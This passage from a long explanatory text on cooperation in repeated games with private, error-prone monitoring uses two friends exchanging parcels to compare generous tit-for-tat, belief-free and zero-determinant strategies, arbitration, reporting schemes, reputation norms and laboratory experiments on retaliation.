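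Bhaskar and Obara describe two ways to make a long relationship behave like a short one. If both players can see a public random event, such as a lottery draw, they can agree to forget the past and restart the game after certain results. To lower their effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.4, Ana and Ben would have to restart in about 58% of months. They could also use Glenn Ellison's method of dividing the relationship into separate games that take turns. They would need 18 games, since 0.95¹⁸ is about 0.4, and Ana would respond to a missing parcel a year and a half later.

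Neither arrangement is attractive for two friends with parcels. At w = 0.4 each averages about 1.63 a round, and no version of the scheme gets above roughly 1.8 with 5% misreading (these are original calculations). The result matters mainly for theory. As errors become rarer, the starting probability can approach one and the average payoff 2. The method also extends to more than two players and to richer signals, if a player who sees a good signal can be confident the partner saw one too.

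### Making beliefs irrelevant

In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever private history the partner has. Ana therefore does not have to guess what Ben has seen. Even if she secretly learned all of it, she would have no reason to change her plans.

According to Olszewski, Michele Piccione was the first to use this idea, in an article published in 2002, to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect private signals. Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved the same result with a much simpler construction.

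In Olszewski's own, simpler example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Both players cooperate after a good signal and sometimes defect after a bad one. This is generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) in a donation game. The strategy is belief-free if the probability of defecting after a bad signal makes the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

In the running example, this happens when Ana forgives at the deterrence limit, g ≈ 0.61. What Ben saves by keeping a parcel then equals what he can expect to lose next month, whatever he has done before, whatever he thinks Ana has seen and whatever she intends to do this month. The whole problem of inference therefore disappears. You can check the result by comparing two extreme plans over the 20 rounds that Ben can expect to play:

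| Ben's plan | First round | Average in later rounds | Total over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 1.94 | 38.9 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1.89 | 38.9 |

Any mixture of the two plans, including GTFT itself, gives the same total. If both players use GTFT with g ≈ 0.61, each cooperates in about 97% of rounds and gets an average payoff of about 1.94, compared with 2 for perfect cooperation. The randomised trigger scheme yields at most 1.8 and requires a lottery and 18 separate games, which GTFT does not.

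The calculation is this simple only because defecting in a donation game gains the same amount whatever the partner does. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so a single forgiveness rate cannot balance both. The player has to take its own last move into account as well. Solving the equations for w = 0.95 and ε = 0.05 gives, as one possibility:

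| Own last move | Partner seemed to cooperate | Partner seemed to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 100% | 53% |
| Defected | 57% | 33% |

The entries are the chances of cooperating in the next round. If a player uses this rule and starts by cooperating, the partner averages 2.89 out of 3 whatever the partner does. Unlike GTFT, the rule no longer leaves the partner exactly indifferent if the player slips without noticing, because the player then looks up the wrong row.

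### Why follow a rule that pays the same as breaking it?

If Ana uses GTFT with g ≈ 0.61, Ben averages 1.94 a round whether he always sends his parcel or never does, so he has no reason to prefer cooperating or defecting. But Ana averages about 2.02 a round if he always sends it and loses about 0.65 a round if he never does.

This makes the equilibrium fragile in a population. Suppose everyone uses this version of GTFT and a few players who always defect arrive. Against GTFT players, defectors earn as much as GTFT players do. Against a defector, another defector gets 0, but a GTFT player gets −0.65. Defectors therefore do better on average in any mixture of the two, and their share keeps growing.

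Heller shows that the problem is general. He calls an equilibrium weakly stable if no sequence of such invasions leads from it to a strategy that cannot be invaded. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only weakly stable belief-free equilibrium is for both players to always defect. The cooperative strategies of Piccione and of Ely and Välimäki are not weakly stable, and in most cases constant defectors can invade them directly. The particular equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara constructed are not weakly stable either.

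Exact indifference is also sensitive to the numbers. If each parcel is worth 2.9 instead of 3, or if w is 0.94 instead of 0.95, Ben does better by never sending one. If either number is slightly higher than assumed, he does better by always sending one, and then Ana's defections go unpunished. Cavounidis and Takahashi, in *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games*, look for strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors (w in the running example). With independent private signals, only mutual defection in every round of the prisoner's dilemma meets that requirement.

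Olszewski attributes a related criticism to Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris. It starts from John Harsanyi's justification of random choice, which is that people who appear to randomise may be responding to small private changes in their payoffs. Ben might send the parcel when he has a free afternoon and keep it when he hasn't. The equilibrium requires him to send it less often just after he has seen Ana defect, but it is hard to see why his free afternoons should become rarer then. Heller cites a theorem by Marcin Pęski that makes this criticism precise. If players' preferences vary slightly in this way, their strategies depend on only a limited number of past rounds, and their signals are rich enough in a technical sense, then every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of playing an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round.

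Defenders of belief-free strategies can reply that the alternatives are fragile too. Heller cites a result of Sugaya and Takahashi (2013) that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. He says that this result and his own together suggest that mutual defection is the only outcome robust to changes in both monitoring and the partner's behaviour. If so, replacing belief-free cooperation with another form of cooperation would not achieve robustness in both respects.

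Stable cooperation is possible if the players' signals are sufficiently correlated. In 2011, Michihiro Kandori proposed a weaker condition, under which players need correct beliefs only about the signal their partner received in the last round. Under this condition, enough correlation can make players strictly prefer to follow the rule instead of being indifferent. Communication can also remove the indifference about moves, leaving players indifferent only about whether to report their signals truthfully. When Heller wrote, it was an open question whether cooperation could be stable with independent signals and no communication.

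In practice, the simplest response is to forgive a little less often than the limit allows. If Ana and Ben both use g = 0.5, each averages about 1.92. Ben would get 1.65 by always defecting, so he now has a clear reason to cooperate. He could get 1.93 by never retaliating, so GTFT is not quite his best reply, but he would gain only about 0.01 a round by switching, and the switch would make him more forgiving. Two people who have agreed on a rule can probably accept that. In a population where people copy success, indirect invasion is still possible.

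Belief-free theory also describes people's behavior poorly. When signals are more accurate, a smaller chance of punishment is enough to keep a partner indifferent. In the running example, the chance of retaliating after a bad signal should fall from 58% to 39% as the misreading rate falls from 20% to 5%. Heller cites an experiment in which people instead retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate.

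### What the folk theorems prove

A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than they could guarantee themselves. In the donation game, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by always defecting. Game theorists proved such theorems for games in which everyone sees the same record, but the question remained open much longer for games with private signals.

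Ely and Välimäki proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma that holds if the signals are accurate enough. The theorem allows the signals to be private and independent, and the players can use strategies with a finite number of states.

Unequal payoffs are harder to achieve than equal ones, as another of Olszewski's examples shows. For Ana to do better than Ben, she can have some free months in which she keeps her parcel without consequences, but Ben must still have a reason to send his every month. Ana cannot respond to Ben's conduct in her free months, so she has to postpone those responses to the other months. In Olszewski's game, she must respond to each defection with a probability slightly above one half. If every second month is free, she sometimes has to respond to two defections at once, which would require a probability above one. Olszewski therefore makes slightly fewer than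 half of the months free, m out of every 2m + 1.

In most other games, belief-free strategies cannot produce every payoff needed for a folk theorem. Johannes Hörner and Olszewski overcame this limitation in 2006 by dividing the game into long blocks of rounds and making beliefs irrelevant only at the start of each block. Within a block, players have strict incentives. Their theorem covers games with any finite number of players and actions, provided that the possible payoffs are varied enough for the players to reward and punish each person separately. It requires almost perfect monitoring but no communication.

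In a working paper, Sugaya (2012) explains that players can keep something close to common knowledge of the relevant history if monitoring is almost perfect or if they nearly always receive the same signal, because each player then has a good idea of what the others have seen. With private signals in general, players may lose this common knowledge and fail to coordinate. Sugaya quotes Kandori's description of the problem as one of the best-known open questions in economic theory.

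*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) resolves this problem for two players. The theorem does not require accurate signals, communication or a public random device. It holds generically (for all but exceptional ways in which signals might depend on moves), provided that each player can receive enough different signals. If the players can also talk, *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) requires only that the signals satisfy a statistical condition called individual full rank, but it covers only payoffs better than those of an equilibrium of the single round.

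The theorems show that suitable strategies exist once players are patient enough, but they don't give a designer a strategy to use or establish that a w of 0.95 is high enough. Strategies that divide play into long blocks are of little use to a pair that expects only 20 rounds. If Ana can distinguish only "parcel" from "no parcel", she may also have too few signals for Sugaya's theorem to apply.

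Even with better proofs, a folk theorem would cover every payoff above the minimum, so it would support an arrangement in which both friends average 0.1 just as well as one in which they average 1.9. The theorem shows that cooperation is not ruled out, but a designer still has to find a rule and get both sides to adopt it.

A limit on what any strategy could achieve would be more useful for ruling out cases where cooperation can't be sustained. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give an upper bound on the strength of players' incentives. The bound depends on how much players discount the future, how precise their monitoring is and how much their payoffs vary, and it applies to both public and private monitoring.

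### Controlling the relation between the two payoffs

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relation between its own average payoff and the partner's, whatever the partner does. They called such rules zero-determinant strategies because the relation follows from setting a determinant to zero. The partner's private history doesn't affect the relation, so nobody has to estimate that history.

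In the donation game, GTFT is such a strategy, and you can see why without using determinants. Let y be the share of rounds in which Ben cooperates and x the share in which Ana does, counting each round by the chance that the relationship lasts that long. Ana starts by cooperating. After that, she cooperates with probability p' if Ben has just cooperated and q' if he has just defected, so

x = (1 − w) + w[q' + (p' − q')y]

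Ana's average payoff is 3y − x and Ben's is 3x − y. Both are linear in y, so the pair of payoffs always lies on one line, whatever pattern Ben follows. The table gives two points on that line for w = 0.95 and 5% misreading.

| Ana's rule | Ben never cooperates: Ana / Ben | Ben always cooperates: Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | −0.10 / 0.29 | 2.05 / 1.86 |
| GTFT, g = 1/3 | −0.40 / 1.20 | 2.03 / 1.91 |
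| GTFT, g ≈ 0.61 | −0.65 / 1.94 | 2.02 / 1.94 |

The belief-free version of GTFT in the last row is an Equalizer, a strategy that fixes the partner's payoff. With g = 1/3, the line slopes upwards. Ben can increase his own payoff only by cooperating more, and Ana gains about 3.4 units for every unit he gains. Other strategies of this kind include extortion, in which the player's payoff is at least as high as the partner's, and generous strategies, in which the player accepts the smaller share.

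Without errors, tit-for-tat makes the two players' long-run payoffs equal whatever the partner does, as Ueda (2025) notes in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*. With 5% misreading, Ana's tit-for-tat no longer does this, as the first row shows. She earns more than a partner who always cooperates, because she sometimes withholds a parcel he has earned.

No other rule based on the last round can restore the guarantee. In *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, Mamiya and Ichinose (2019) searched for every such rule that enforces a linear relationship between the players' payoffs when they misread each other. They found only zero-determinant strategies and unconditional ones, which cooperate with the same probability after every outcome. Earlier work had shown that zero-determinant strategies could exist under these errors, but had examined only one of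 the ways the determinant can be zero.

Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, give equations that such a strategy must satisfy when players can misread moves and the game has a limited expected length. Under these equations, a line can pass through full mutual cooperation, where each player gets 2, only if Ana always cooperates. If she ever retaliated, she would sometimes punish a partner who had cooperated, which would move their payoffs off this point. Likewise, a line can pass through mutual defection, where each player gets 0, only if she always defects. A guarantee of equal payoffs would require a line through both points, so even rare misreadings rule it out.

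Equalizers survive moderate error rates, but the range of payoffs they can impose becomes narrower. Applying the formulas of Mamiya and colleagues to the running example gives:

| Misreading rate | Payoffs Ana can impose on Ben | Lowest w at which an Equalizer exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.06 to 1.94 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.13 to 1.88 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.33 to 1.67 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.83 |

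No Equalizer exists when the misreading rate is one third or higher, however long the relationship is likely to last. With Axelrod's payoffs, the cut-off falls to two sevenths, or about 29%.

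## Creating a record that both sides accept

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and Don't Look Back in Anger both end a quarrel but leave Ana and Ben with different accounts of it. The alternative is to give them one account to act on. Like the courier's tracking page, this account can be wrong and still work if both follow it. But it is hard to find a source that both will consult, and will follow even when one of them is sure it is wrong.

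### Calling in a third party

Boyd and Mathew propose a strategy called arbitration tit-for-tat (ATFT). As under contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT), a player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing, but ATFT assigns standing differently. A player who perceives an unjustified defection asks a third-party arbitrator whether it happened, and the arbitrator answers correctly with probability a. If the arbitrator finds that it did, the defector goes into bad standing. Otherwise, the player who appealed does. A player in bad standing recovers by cooperating, unless the arbitrator finds in the same round that it has appealed without cause.

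Suppose Ben's payment fails in round 1 (D*) and he believes he sent the parcel. Ana appeals.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ruling: Ana's move | C | D | C |
| Correct ruling: Ben's move | D* | C | C |
| Correct ruling: standing after the round | Ana good, Ben bad | Both good | Both good |
| Incorrect ruling: Ana's move | C | C | C |
| Incorrect ruling: Ben's move | D* | D | C |
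| Incorrect ruling: standing after the round | Ana bad, Ben good | Both good | Both good |

After the correct ruling, Ben still thinks he paid, but he knows he is officially in the wrong, so he cooperates while Ana punishes him. After the incorrect ruling, Ana accepts punishment for a justified complaint. Cooperation resumes in round 3 either way, because both players know which of them must accept punishment.

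The ruling affects how the friends share the loss from the error, but the pair earns 4 over the two rounds instead of 8 whether or not the ruling is correct. A correct ruling leaves each friend with 2, whereas an incorrect one leaves Ana with −2 and Ben with 6. The arbitrator's accuracy matters for incentives, but the unchanged total explains why Boyd and Mathew find that accuracy hardly affects the payoff of two ATFT players.

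Ben does better by accepting a ruling even if he considers it false. If he cooperates while Ana punishes him, his expected total is 37, as under CTFT (ignoring further errors). If he refuses, he saves 1 now, but Ana will appeal again, and a 90% accurate arbitrator will probably keep him in bad standing, so his expected total is about 35.5. His opinion of the ruling doesn't change these totals, because Ana's next move depends only on the ruling.

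### How accurate the arbitrator must be

Two temptations set the standard, and when errors are rare you can work out both from a single round.

If Ben defects on purpose, he gains 1 immediately. In the next round he gets −1 if the ruling is correct and 3 if it isn't, an average of 3 − 4a, instead of 2. Defecting therefore leaves him worse off if 0.95(4a − 1) is more than 1, which requires an accuracy a above about 0.51.

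Ana, on the other hand, might let a defection pass rather than risk losing an appeal. If she says nothing, she gets 2 in the next round. If she appeals, she gets 3 when the arbitrator agrees with her and −1 when it doesn't, an average of 4a − 1. Appealing is better if a is above 0.75, or b/(b + c) in general. Boyd and Mathew report this as the approximate threshold when errors are rare.

As errors become more common, the accuracy needed to deter deliberate defection rises to about 0.8, while the accuracy needed to make appealing worthwhile falls but stays above 0.5. The first rises partly because a punished player loses cooperation that might have failed anyway. An accuracy of 0.9 is enough even if half of all intended cooperation fails.

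Arbitrators may also want payment. If each appeal costs the player who makes it k, the threshold for rare errors becomes

a > (b + k/w)/(b + c)

With k = 0.1 this is about 0.78, which is hardly any change. With k = 0.5, half the cost of a parcel, it is 0.88, close to the value of nearly 0.9 that Boyd and Mathew found numerically. The victim bears the cost k, so it has little effect on whether a player gains by defecting deliberately.

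A coin toss would be cheaper, and both friends could see the result. It would also restore cooperation after an error, since the traces above apply to any ruling that both sides follow. But Ana would win only half her appeals and average 1 in the next round instead of 2, so she would never ask for a toss. Even if she always asked, Ben would gain 1 by keeping a parcel and lose only 0.95 on average. A ruling therefore has to be public to end the quarrel, and it has to depend on what happened, or nobody has a reason to cooperate.

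### Needless appeals and honest mistakes

The penalty for a rejected appeal deters players from inventing offences. If Ana appeals even though she knows that Ben cooperated, she wins only if the arbitrator is wrong. When players rarely make errors, a false complaint benefits her on average only if the arbitrator is wrong more than three quarters of the time.

The same penalty falls on honest complainants. In Boyd and Mathew's model, every defection that a player sees really took place. If Ana can also misread a parcel that arrived, she should appeal only if the arbitrator is more than 75% likely to agree with her. Suppose half the defections she sees are misreadings. She would then win exactly half her appeals however accurate the arbitrator was, so she would let every apparent defection pass, and Ben could occasionally keep a parcel without being punished.

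The penalty is severe because winning an appeal saves Ana 1, but she loses 3 if the appeal is rejected. A lighter version might have her pay Ben 0.5 after a rejected appeal, with both of them continuing to cooperate. She should then appeal whenever her chance of winning is above one third. A 90% accurate arbitrator would still discourage false complaints, which would succeed only 10% of the time. This variant is an original suggestion that Boyd and Mathew's stability results do not cover.

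### Where the arbitrator comes from

Boyd and Mathew assume that a competent third party is already available, because people in small communities watch each other for many other reasons. They cite the Ju/'hoansi foragers of Botswana, who settle conflicts over food sharing by talking as a group until they agree, and Fijian villagers, who discuss other people's conduct and motives while drinking kava. In one study, uninvolved relatives intervened in 38% of family quarrels. Boyd and Mathew suggest that other animals' lack of such arbitration may help explain why reciprocity is rare among them.

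A third party who knows the facts may also favour one side. In Boyd and Mathew's model, when a central individual interacts with a peripheral one, the arbitrator is more likely to excuse a mistaken defection by the central one. Suppose Ana is central and Ben peripheral, and the arbitrator judges 95% of Ben's defections correctly but only 80% of Ana's. If each fails to send a parcel 5% of the time, Ana averages about 1.83 a round and Ben about 1.77 (a rough calculation that ignores overlapping errors). Ben is still clearly better off than he would be with no partner. Boyd and Mathew find that this holds under a wide range of conditions, and that peripheral individuals even prefer a central partner to another peripheral one if the central partner has modestly more to offer.

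Their criterion is whether the disadvantaged player gains from the partnership as a whole. A stricter test is whether that player will appeal. If the arbitrator were right about only 70% of Ana's defections, Ben would still gain from the exchange, but when errors are rare he would do better not to appeal each time she failed to send a parcel. Bias can therefore make arbitration useless to the disadvantaged player well before it is strong enough to make that player leave the partnership.

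### How far the stability proof goes

Boyd and Mathew support their claim of stability in three ways. They first prove that, if the arbitrator is accurate enough, any single departure from the rule lowers a player's expected payoff at every point that two ATFT players can reach. They then calculate how several well-known rivals fare in a population of ATFT players, including constant defectors, unconditional cooperators, Pavlov, GTFT, occasional cheats and players who never appeal. Finally, they use a computer to search for the strongest challenger among strategies based on the last round, for randomly chosen error rates up to 50% and accuracies between 0.5 and 1. ATFT resists this challenger over roughly the same range of error rates and accuracies in which it resists both constant defectors and unconditional cooperators.

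Unconditional cooperators can spread among GTFT players and open the way to defectors. ATFT prevents this because unconditional cooperators earn less than players who appeal. With rare errors and a 90% accurate arbitrator, a player who appeals after a defection averages 2.6 in the next round, while one who doesn't gets 2.

These results do not cover every possible strategy. ATFT depends on what a player intended and on outside rulings, and existing methods could not search the full set of rules that use such information. Boyd and Mathew acknowledge that a more complex strategy that uses arbitration differently might still invade. Among constant defectors, ATFT spreads only after it reaches a minimum share of the population, which is small if arbitration is very accurate and large if it isn't.

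### Reporting to each other

If no third party is available, Ana and Ben could create a record themselves. At the end of each month, both could announce whether a parcel arrived, then base their next moves only on the announcements. Both hear every announcement, so the record is public even if some announcements are false.

In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Matsushima and Kandori (1998) developed this idea for firms that suspect each other of secret price cuts. A firm sees only its own sales, which also vary by chance, so a firm with poor sales may suspect cheating while its rivals notice nothing. Matsushima and Kandori constructed equilibria in which the firms voluntarily disclose what they observed, and proved folk theorems for games with such communication.

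The remaining difficulty is getting players to report honestly. Aoyagi (2005) states in *Collusion through mediated communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring* that public reports can be truthful only if a player's future payoff either does not depend on its own report or also depends on other players' reports. Otherwise the player will always give whichever report gets it the highest payoff.

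Two obvious schemes for the parcels fail this test. If Ana's complaint puts Ben in bad standing, she saves the cost of a parcel whenever she complains, so she will complain every month. If her complaint ends cooperation for good, she will never complain, just as she would ignore a bad signal under the trigger rule, and Ben can defect safely.

A third scheme removes Ana's reason to lie. When she reports a missing parcel, she sends her next one to a food bank, which confirms the delivery to both friends. She gives up 1 whether the parcel goes to Ben or the food bank, so she gains nothing by lying unless she cares about the food bank. Ben loses 3. If she misreads 5% of the time, a public lottery that diverts her parcel after 39% of bad reports is enough to deter him from withholding his own. But she will sometimes punish him for her own misreadings, and if both friends use the scheme, each averages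 about 1.94 a round. GTFT at its deterrence limit gives them the same average without any reports.

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, identifies this source of waste and shows that players can avoid it by delaying their reports. In an original calculation for the parcels, Ana keeps her observations to herself for two months and diverts her parcels only if Ben seemed to defect in both. The chance that she punishes him is 0.25% if he always cooperates and 4.75% if he deliberately defects once. The expected loss from mistaken punishment falls by about half, to roughly 0.03 a round. Ana has to stay silent after the first month because if Ben knew she had seen him cooperate, he could defect in the second without risk of punishment.

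Delay requires a much harsher penalty, because one defection now triggers it so rarely. Ben would have to lose about 25 units, or ten months of parcels. With a delay of three months, the penalty would have to exceed 500 units, but the whole relationship is worth only 40 to him. Delay can therefore remove most of the waste for very patient players, but not for a pair who expect 20 rounds.

Having more players also helps. Compte points out that players are reluctant to reveal information that will trigger a sanction against themselves. With three or more players, the group may be able to detect a defection without asking everyone for evidence. Compte proves a folk theorem for that case, covering payoffs better than those of a single-round equilibrium. There is no equally general result for two players, although they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

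McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2005), in *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games*, give another reason why having many witnesses helps. They combine everyone's reports into one public signal and call a player informationally small if that player's report is unlikely to change the signal much. An informationally small player gains little by lying, so a small penalty is enough to deter it. If twenty neighbours report on whether Ben sent his parcel, each of them is informationally small, but if Ana is the only witness, her report is the entire record. A village that discusses a dispute until it reaches a consensus may therefore be a better source of rulings than either party, even if no single villager is well informed.

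### A mediator who saw nothing

Aoyagi shows that a mediator can help two players without observing anything. It secretly tells each player which move to make before each round and collects their reports afterwards. Most instructions are to cooperate, but a few are to defect. The mediator ends cooperation if a player's report doesn't match the other player's instruction.

Suppose the mediator tells Ben to defect 10% of the time and Ana misreads 5% of his moves. If she sees a defection, there is a 68% chance that he was following an instruction, so an honest report is more likely than a false one to match the instruction. The mediator has to order defections more often than Ana misreads moves, or she will assume that any defection she sees is her own mistake.

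This simple version is much too fragile for Ana and Ben. Even if both are honest, at least one report will fail to match in almost 10% of months, so cooperation would end after about ten months on average. Aoyagi's folk theorem therefore requires almost perfect monitoring. Unlike the two-player theorems of Compte and of Matsushima and Kandori, it doesn't restrict the payoffs of a single round. Aoyagi also assumes that the mediator has no interests of its own. He gives an example of confidential mediation in which a trade journal privately asked the four big American carmakers for their production plans, published them, and then privately asked for revisions.

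### Reputations that everyone shares

If both sides act on one record, it should matter less whether an error arose in carrying out a move or in observing it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) offers a way to check this. It studies indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation, no matter whom those people helped before. In each round, one randomly chosen member of a very large population can give up c so that another gains b. A social norm determines whom to help and how to judge the helper afterwards.

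The model includes three kinds of error. A judgement is reversed with probability μ, someone who intends to help fails with probability μₑ, and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability ϵ. Each error changes the chance that a given choice leads to a good reputation, and failed help also reduces the average benefit and cost. With these adjustments, the test for stability has the same form as before. The improvement in reputation from helping must be worth more than the cost where the norm prescribes helping, and less than the cost where the norm prescribes refusing.

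The result is especially simple for two well-known norms, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Both approve of refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, but Stern Judging also condemns anyone who does help such a person. Each norm is stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ϵ)]

If all three error rates are 5%, the benefit must be at least 1.23 times the cost. The minimum rises to 2.6 times the cost at 20% and 3.6 times at 25%. The running example meets the requirement at 20% but not at 25%. Failing to help and getting away with a refusal enter the formula in the same way, so under these norms a 10% rate of either has the same effect on stability.

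Glynatsi and colleagues analyse only misperceptions that favour the person who refused, reasoning that defectors have a motive to disguise what they did. Their analysis extends easily to the more familiar case, in which observers mistake help for a refusal. If that is the only misperception, its rate replaces ϵ in the formula. Under a shared record, the misreading that traps two CTFT players is therefore no harder to handle than an equally frequent slip.

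The two error rates are not interchangeable under every norm. Under the norm called Standing, for example, implementation errors and perception errors also affect the value of a good reputation in different ways. The same test still applies, but each kind of error needs its own calculation.

Generosity can also be built into shared records. Under a norm called Generous Scoring, people who refuse to help still receive a good reputation with probability 1 − c/(b(1 − 2μ)), or 63% in the running example with μ = 0.05. This probability equals the deterrence limit for GTFT with w = 1, and like that limit it gives helping and refusing the same payoff.

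All these results assume that everyone always agrees about everyone's reputation. When observers mistake one move for another, they all make the same mistake, and even the person they misjudge goes by the resulting label. A perception error, as Glynatsi and colleagues use the term, is therefore a false entry in a public record. Their conditions show what such a record can achieve once people accept it, but not how to get two people who remember events differently to accept it. They call the assumption of agreement a strong idealization and note that private assessment, in which people may disagree about who is in good standing, is a better model of many real interactions.

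## Testing the choice against human play

Ana and Ben cannot look up which of them was mistaken, but an experimenter can, because laboratory software records the move each player chose, the move the software carried out and what it showed the partner. The experimenter can also decide which kind of error occurs and who finds out about it, then watch whether people retaliate, forgive or accept punishment.

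### Private and shared misreadings

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared three versions of the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. The detailed figures below come from the paper's 2015 discussion-paper version. Each of the 206 participants played only one version of the game, in a series of matches, each with a new partner. After every round, the match continued with probability 0.9.

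A player's points depended on their own move and on a signal about the partner's move:

| | Good signal | Bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 46 | 8 |
| Player defects | 54 | 16 |

The signal was correct 90% of the time. On average, mutual cooperation earned each player 42.2 points and mutual defection 19.8, while a lone defector earned 50.2 and the partner 11.8. This is a donation game in which cooperating takes 8 points from the player and gives the partner 30.4.

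The computer always carried out the chosen move, so all the errors were perception errors. With private monitoring, players saw only the signal about their partner. With public monitoring, both players saw both signals, so Ben would know when Ana had misread him. With perfect monitoring, players saw the actual moves, but their points still varied at random by the same amount. As in Herrera and Kydd's model, players who misread a move lost points as a result, so nobody could use their score to correct a misreading. After each match, everyone saw the full history of moves and signals.

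| Last four matches | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Rounds in which both made the same move | 72% | 71% | 66% |

People with private signals cooperated as often as people who saw every move correctly. Their moves also matched their partners' moves about 12 percentage points more often than independent choices would have. Cooperation was highest when both players saw the same faulty signals, but the difference from private signals was not statistically significant over all rounds, so this is only weak evidence that sharing the signals helped.

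If participants used the belief-free version of generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), they would cooperate 29 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one under perfect monitoring, and 37 points more often under either kind of noisy monitoring. The observed differences were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public and 30 under private. People reacted most strongly when they could be sure what their partner had done, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In round 2 alone, however, the reaction was weakest under perfect monitoring, although those differences were not significant.

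Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used. They started with a list of candidate strategies and found the mixture that best explained the observed moves, allowing for occasional lapses. The table lists some of these strategies with the estimated share of participants who used each.

| Strategy | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
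| Always cooperate | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Grim Trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Grim Trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Two defections after two bad signals in a row | 8% | 16% | 0% |
| Sum2 | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| Pavlov | 2% | 3% | 0% |

Sum2 keeps a running count that starts at 0 and stays between −2 and 2. It adds one for each good signal, subtracts one for each bad signal, and cooperates unless the count is negative. Suppose several good signals have raised Ana's count to 2. A single misreading lowers it to 1, so she keeps cooperating and Ben never learns of the mistake. In round 1, however, her count is still 0, so one bad signal takes it to −1 and she defects in round 2. If Ben also misreads her in round 1, both defect, and only further misreadings can restore cooperation.

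That early suspicion makes sense in this laboratory. With 39% of participants defecting in round 1, a bad signal in that round means an 85% chance that the partner really did defect. The theoretical argument for ignoring a first bad signal assumes that Ana is certain Ben will cooperate, but these participants had no reason to be certain about their partners. After a long run of good signals, a bad one is much more likely to be a misreading.

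People who had cooperated and seen only good signals were more likely to overlook a first bad signal under public or private monitoring than under perfect monitoring. The published abstract likewise reports more lenient and more complex strategies under noisy monitoring. The discussion paper also described players as less forgiving under private than under public monitoring, but the estimated difference was not significant, and the published abstract omits this claim.

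### How retaliation changes with accuracy

In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) kept all signals private. The signals were correct 90% of the time for half of the 224 participants and 70% of the time for the other half. Cooperating cost 10 points and gave the partner 55. Matches were long, with a continuation probability of 29/30. As in the previous experiment, the computer carried out every move correctly, so the only errors were perception errors. Players had printed and recorded instructions and could review their own moves and the signals they had received.

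| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 85% | 60% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92% | 73% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56% | 44% |
| Difference between the two | 36 points | 29 points |
| Difference predicted by GTFT equilibrium | 24 points | 47 points |

GTFT equilibrium requires stronger retaliation when signals are less accurate, but these participants reacted slightly less to the signals. Cooperation fell after both good and bad signals, but more after good ones. Participants had therefore not become more forgiving, and a partner who cooperated could expect less cooperation in return.

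If players responded only to the last signal, a player who defected saved 10 points but lost about 15 in the next round when signals were 90% accurate, and only about 6 when they were 70% accurate. Defecting therefore gave a higher score in the less accurate condition, yet people still cooperated in 60% of rounds. Anyone who chooses GTFT for a noisy relationship cannot assume that partners will work out the correct amount of retaliation.

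Kayaba and colleagues estimate that about 60% to 80% of their participants used some form of GTFT, a term they also apply to rules that may defect after a good signal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the popularity of Sum2 in the other experiment, because the two lists of candidate strategies differed. Aoyagi and colleagues included no strategies that forgive at random, while Kayaba and colleagues included dozens. The Kayaba list, as described in their paper, also contained several strategies that wait for two or three bad signals, but not Sum2.

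A player who sometimes overlooks a bad signal could be forgiving at random or keeping count. We can tell which by comparing how often people cooperate after one bad signal and after two in a row. A GTFT player is equally likely to forgive in both cases, while a player who keeps count is less likely to forgive the second.

### When people can recognise an accident

In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) created implementation errors in two conditions. The computer reversed a player's chosen move, whether cooperation or defection, with probability 1/8. Players saw both actual moves, so they knew when their own move had been reversed. In one of the two conditions, they also saw the move their partner had intended. A third condition had no errors, and players again saw both moves. The continuation probability was 7/8. The instructions explained only the rules of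 each participant's own condition.

Both players already agree on what happened, so comparing play when intentions are shown with play when they are hidden isolates the effect of knowing whether the partner acted intentionally.

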